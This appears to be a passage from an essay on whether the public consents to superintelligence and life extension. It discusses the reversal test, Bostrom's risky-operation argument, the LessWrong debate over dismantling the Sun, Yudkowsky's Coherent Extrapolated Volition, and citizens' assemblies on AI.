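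The test only requires people to give a reason for opposing longer lives, and can't prove that longer lives are better. Many people have such a reason. Most Americans in Pew's 2013 survey expected much longer lives to strain natural resources, and most expected only the wealthy to get the treatments. These are objections to a particular change and the way it would happen. Someone who raises them could welcome the same lifespan if it came slowly and everyone could afford the treatments.

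Most Americans don't seem to think the present lifespan is ideal either. They typically wanted to live about a decade beyond life expectancy, far less than transhumanists want.

The reversal test is less useful for superintelligence. Someone who opposes more powerful AI might be happy to go back to the AI of 2020, in which case she passes easily because she isn't defending the status quo. The risk of extinction is also a reason for caution that doesn't depend on attachment to the present. Bostrom and Ord recognised that an unfamiliar change carries risks, but replied that its unforeseen benefits might be just as large. Those benefits can't make up for an accident that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to enjoy them, although people who would otherwise die soon might still accept the risk.

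Finally, the test concerns which outcomes are good, not who may choose them. If it showed that most Americans turned down a longer life out of bias, that would be a reason to argue with them, but it would not entitle anyone to risk their lives in order to extend them.

### Bostrom's risky operation

Twenty years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) made a much more direct case for taking the risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone alive today will die before long unless medicine improves enormously. Refusing superintelligence is therefore not a safe choice for people alive today, whose interests are the only ones he considers in this paper.

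His simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be about 1/0.0007, or some 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

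(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds when x is below about 97%.

This number depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom accepts that people may value their thousandth year less than their fortieth, and notes that few would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Later versions of his model account for this and for the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. In many cases the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, because researchers learn most about safety once they have the real system.

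The obvious reply is that many people don't share his wish for a much longer life. Suppose a woman of 40 expects to reach 80 and, like the median American, wants to live to about 90. If she sees no value in any year after that, superintelligence can give her at most 50 more years that she values, instead of 40. The most risk she should accept is then 1 − 40/50, or 20%. She might accept more if it also made those years much better, but she has no reason to accept 97%.

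Bostrom uses the term "full cup" for the view that about 70 years of life is enough. He thinks people who hold this view confuse old age with the pain, illness and loneliness that now come with it. Donner and colleagues' study partly supports him, since a guarantee of good health made more Americans want to reach 120, though a quarter still did not. Bostrom also cites research on hospital patients over 80. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, though they were valuing one more year of life rather than a thousand.

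His model also predicts that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence soonest, because they have the least to lose. In American surveys, however, older and poorer people are less keen on advanced AI than younger and richer people.

Bostrom anticipates this in a footnote, where he says that people may think AI is riskier than he assumes, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or misunderstand their own interests. Only the last is a reason to give their answers less weight. For example, a grandmother who would turn down an extra century of life to keep her grandchildren safe isn't making a mistake.

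The comparison with surgery brings back the question of consent, because a doctor may not operate on an unwilling patient, even if the operation would on average lengthen his life. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on eight billion people at once, and the polls suggest that most Americans have not agreed to it. Bostrom says his calculations don't by themselves imply any policy recommendation, though he lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to secret or military projects, or a temporary halt might become a permanent ban.

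Haggstrom called the position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. He is a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician who worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. In the simple model, a man of his age has more to gain from haste than a student does.

### One Sun for everybody

People who want different futures could pursue them separately. Those who want to upload their minds or live on Mars would do so, and everyone else would keep Earth as it is. This would suit the many Americans who don't want to leave Earth but don't object to others going. It works as long as one group's choice doesn't interfere with the other's.

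A dispute on the forum LessWrong shows where deciding by public preference might stop working. The post *On Eating the Sun* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would likely take the Sun apart within 10,000 years, but not that anyone should do so. The Sun contains nearly all the matter and energy within four light-years, and its mass could be made into an enormous number of computers.

One critic replied that most people will want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and having children there. He thought that under any vaguely democratic government they would never agree to dismantle the Sun, and that dismantling it would probably take a dictatorship that killed the Amish or uploaded them by force.

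Other participants thought a compromise was possible. One pointed out in *On Eating the Sun* that less than a billionth of the Sun's present output could power artificial light that would make the sky look almost the same from Earth. Another estimated that delaying expansion through the universe by two years would put 200 galaxies, or 80 trillion stars, permanently out of reach. He asked whether it was worth losing them so that the Amish could have the real Sun instead of a replica. A third objected that majorities have also disliked dense housing and the switch from horses to cars, and that people who have barely thought about a question shouldn't be able to block such changes.

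The housing comparison is partly fair, since a majority can be short-sighted about harm to others. But a city can demolish an unpopular block of flats, whereas a family that rejects the replica Sun would have nowhere else on Earth to live and would depend forever on machines that somebody else controls.

Part of the dispute is about timing. The critic suggested that expansion could start from Alpha Centauri, or from a tenth of one percent of the Sun, without affecting Earth. One proposal was to give everyone now alive an equal share of the reachable universe and let them trade. If delaying use of the Sun by a year would lose about a billionth of the reachable universe, or roughly eight people's shares, then 80 people could secure that delay by each giving up a tenth of their share. Traditional communities could keep making that trade for a long time. But somebody would have to enforce the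 deal against AI systems or colonists far more powerful than the people they had promised to leave in peace.

Shared risks are a harder problem than shared resources, and they come much sooner. If a group that wants superintelligence builds one and loses control of it, people who stayed away from AI will die too. Space settlers might also threaten those who stay behind. Torres has argued that humans who spread through space would evolve into different species and fight one another endlessly.

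*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, argues that such beings would have left the aggression of biological evolution behind. It also calculates that scattering our galaxy's stars would take the energy in more than 3,000 Suns, and dismisses weapons able to destroy galaxies as fantasy. This is convincing about galaxies, but a colony in the solar system wouldn't need anything so powerful to threaten Earth. A colony that learned to steer asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it.

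Letting each group follow its own preference is therefore most plausible for choices that stay private or distant. It could work for a few thousand people on Mars, and perhaps for uploading. For superintelligence, it would work only if those who build it could guarantee the safety of those who don't want it, which they can't do at present.

### What people would want if they knew more

The participant who wanted to disregard people who had barely thought about the question was appealing to better-informed preferences. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took this idea furthest in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what a superintelligence should do if humans could build one that followed their instructions.

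Yudkowsky gives the example of a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. If you know it is in box B and hand him box A, you do what he asked but not what he wanted. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be (the extrapolation). The AI would then act only where humanity's wishes agreed (the coherence), and leave people alone where those wishes conflicted.

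He meant this partly as a safeguard against people like himself. A programmer who wrote his own morality into a superintelligence would permanently fix the values of one person from one century. An AI that consulted all of humanity would give its builders no special say, so people would have less reason to fight over who builds it first.

But somebody has to design the extrapolation. Suppose a devout woman believes that uploading is a sin. One designer might count losing her faith as learning more, and the AI would then predict that she would choose to upload. Another might count growing wiser within her faith as learning more, and the AI would predict that she would refuse. Both designers could claim to have followed her deeper wishes, and she would have no way to check. The critic in *On Eating the Sun* feared a cruder method, in which a dictatorship would raise people's "intelligence and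 wisdom" by force until they agreed with its plans, and then destroy their bodies with the consent of the new minds.

It is also unclear what better-informed people would want. People who did well on the Future of Life Institute's AI test were more opposed to superhuman AI, while people who know more about space are keener on exploring it. Neither pattern shows that knowledge changes minds. Technologists who assume the public would agree with them if it understood the subject are guessing, and the current evidence on superintelligence is slightly against them.

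Nobody knows how to carry out Yudkowsky's procedure, and he considered his description of it obsolete soon after he wrote it. He now calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky still seems to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A more modest way to find out what people would think if they knew more is to give some of them time to learn. Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose members by lot so that they resemble the population in age, sex, education and so on. The members hear from specialists who disagree, question them, discuss the subject in small groups and then vote on recommendations. They do the extrapolating themselves, and everyone can see what they read and whom they heard.

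Assemblies can handle divisive moral questions. In 2017, 64% of the members of a 99-citizen Irish assembly recommended legalising abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, after a national campaign, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The two votes were on different questions, but the assembly was a better guide to the result than many politicians had expected.

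Those on AI have mostly considered narrower questions. In 2019, two British citizens' juries with 36 members in all spent five days discussing whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or able to explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important as accuracy. An ordinary poll asking whether AI should explain its decisions would very likely have found a large majority in favour, without showing that people would give up the explanation for a better diagnosis.

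During Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought together a People's Panel of 11 members of the public, who attended talks and questioned specialists for several days. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI in which citizens would sit alongside governments and companies.

In the largest exercise, in October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held online discussions with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, most participants in each country thought AI had had a positive effect, and most would let chatbots behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a chatbot. Meta, which sponsored the exercise, sells chatbots and so had an obvious interest in the results. It asked participants how chatbots should behave, but not whether companies should build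 more powerful AI.

No assembly with published results seems to have decided whether anyone should build superintelligence. The organisers of such an assembly could sway the result through their choice of specialists, so it would need safeguards, such as having the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI each nominate half of the specialists. Researchers could also survey the members and a similar group who did not attend, both before and after, to see how much the discussion changed people's minds.

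Size is also a limitation. Even if the 36 British jurors had been a perfect random sample, the margin of error would have been 16 points, so a narrow vote would be weak evidence of national opinion. A larger assembly would be more precise but cost more, and a British or American one still could not consent on behalf of anyone else. In 2021, organisers held a worldwide assembly on climate change with 100 people drawn by lot. An assembly of that size on superintelligence that matched the world's population would have about 18 members from India and four from the United States.
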